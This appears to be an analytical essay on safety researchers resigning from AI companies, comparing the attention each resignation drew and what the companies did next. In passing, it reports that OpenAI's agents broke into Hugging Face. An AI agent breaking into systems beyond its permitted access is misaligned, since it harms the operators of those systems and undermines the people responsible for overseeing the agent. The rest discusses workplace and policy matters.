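David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He admitted that such essays had become "something of a cliché" and that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues".

Robinson objected to OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He had not met anyone at OpenAI with a background in keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety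 Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He asked companies to use the safety expertise of other industries, and to delay building much more capable models until scientists can ensure that those models behave well when nobody is watching.

Robinson also doubted his own decision. "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought", he wrote, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside. His experience matters to the case for staying because he worked close to every launch and still had little time to argue about how the company worked.

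According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was already strengthening security, expanding its work with outside evaluators and holding back models when necessary. The company didn't take up his suggestion about hiring from other industries.

The essay persuaded some readers because of who wrote it. Matias (2026), a researcher, called Robinson one of the most pragmatic people he knew, and said that when such a person decides a problem can't be solved from inside, others need to take action. Outsiders learn more from a resignation when the person leaving has put up with a lot before.

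### Attention and decisions

| Who left | Attention | What the company did next | Can the resignation take credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | 6.1 million views | Dissolved his team, then set up a safety committee | Perhaps, for the committee |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | About 1 million views | Nothing in response that anyone has reported | No |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Essay in the New York Times | Went ahead with advertising | No |
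| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Over 150 million views | Called for a slower pace and postponed pretraining | Unclear, because the summer's incidents came first |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Essay in The Atlantic | Pointed to changes already under way | No |

The amount of attention doesn't predict what the companies did. Attention seems to matter more to politicians, who need voters to care about a problem before they spend time on it. By early December the senators' interest had not produced a federal law.

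Kokotajlo's resignation changed a company's conduct more clearly than any other, but only after the press revealed the terms of the departure agreement he had refused to sign. He could point to one clause that executives could delete in a week without delaying a product, whereas a demand to stop racing competitors is much harder to meet.

### Do leaving and staying work better together?

Coxon's resignation suggests that scientists who leave and those who stay can help each other. Former employees can speak freely, but listeners may think they are bitter or out of date. Colleagues still at the company can confirm what they say about it, and Nolan says this support is what set Coxon's case apart from earlier ones. Coxon needed his colleagues' support to be believed, and they may not have spoken so bluntly if he hadn't left.

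Sharma's resignation from the same company seven months earlier had no comparable support and got a tiny fraction of the attention. This is only weak evidence that support draws attention, because in those seven months the public had turned against data centres and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Coxon also made a plain accusation, whereas Sharma had written a cryptic letter.

Endorsing the warning was also less risky for staff than it seems. Amodei himself puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, so Hubinger wasn't defying his boss by saying 10%. Some readers were more disturbed by the people who held this view and stayed than by the resignation. Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the replies shocked him more. Others suspect that companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite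 rules that suit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Staff who endorse a warning would be more convincing if they also said what their employer should do differently and what would make them leave.

The draft bill is a case where employees and outside critics need each other. Before the text was public, few outsiders could object to it, and Anthropic's staff may not have known about it either. Once it was public, critics could explain its flaws in detail, and Wiblin asked people inside Anthropic to press the policy team to change it. Staff who do so can point to the public criticism instead of having to raise the issue alone.

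The effect of a resignation also depends on who leaves. Losing a pretraining researcher slows the company somewhat, but losing a safety researcher is likely to make it less careful, unless the departure alarms remaining colleagues or politicians. Most of the well-known resignations have come from safety staff, though Coxon was an exception. If worried researchers deliberately divided the work, those who build more capable models would have more reason to leave, and those who test them would have more reason to stay, as long as managers still act on the test results.
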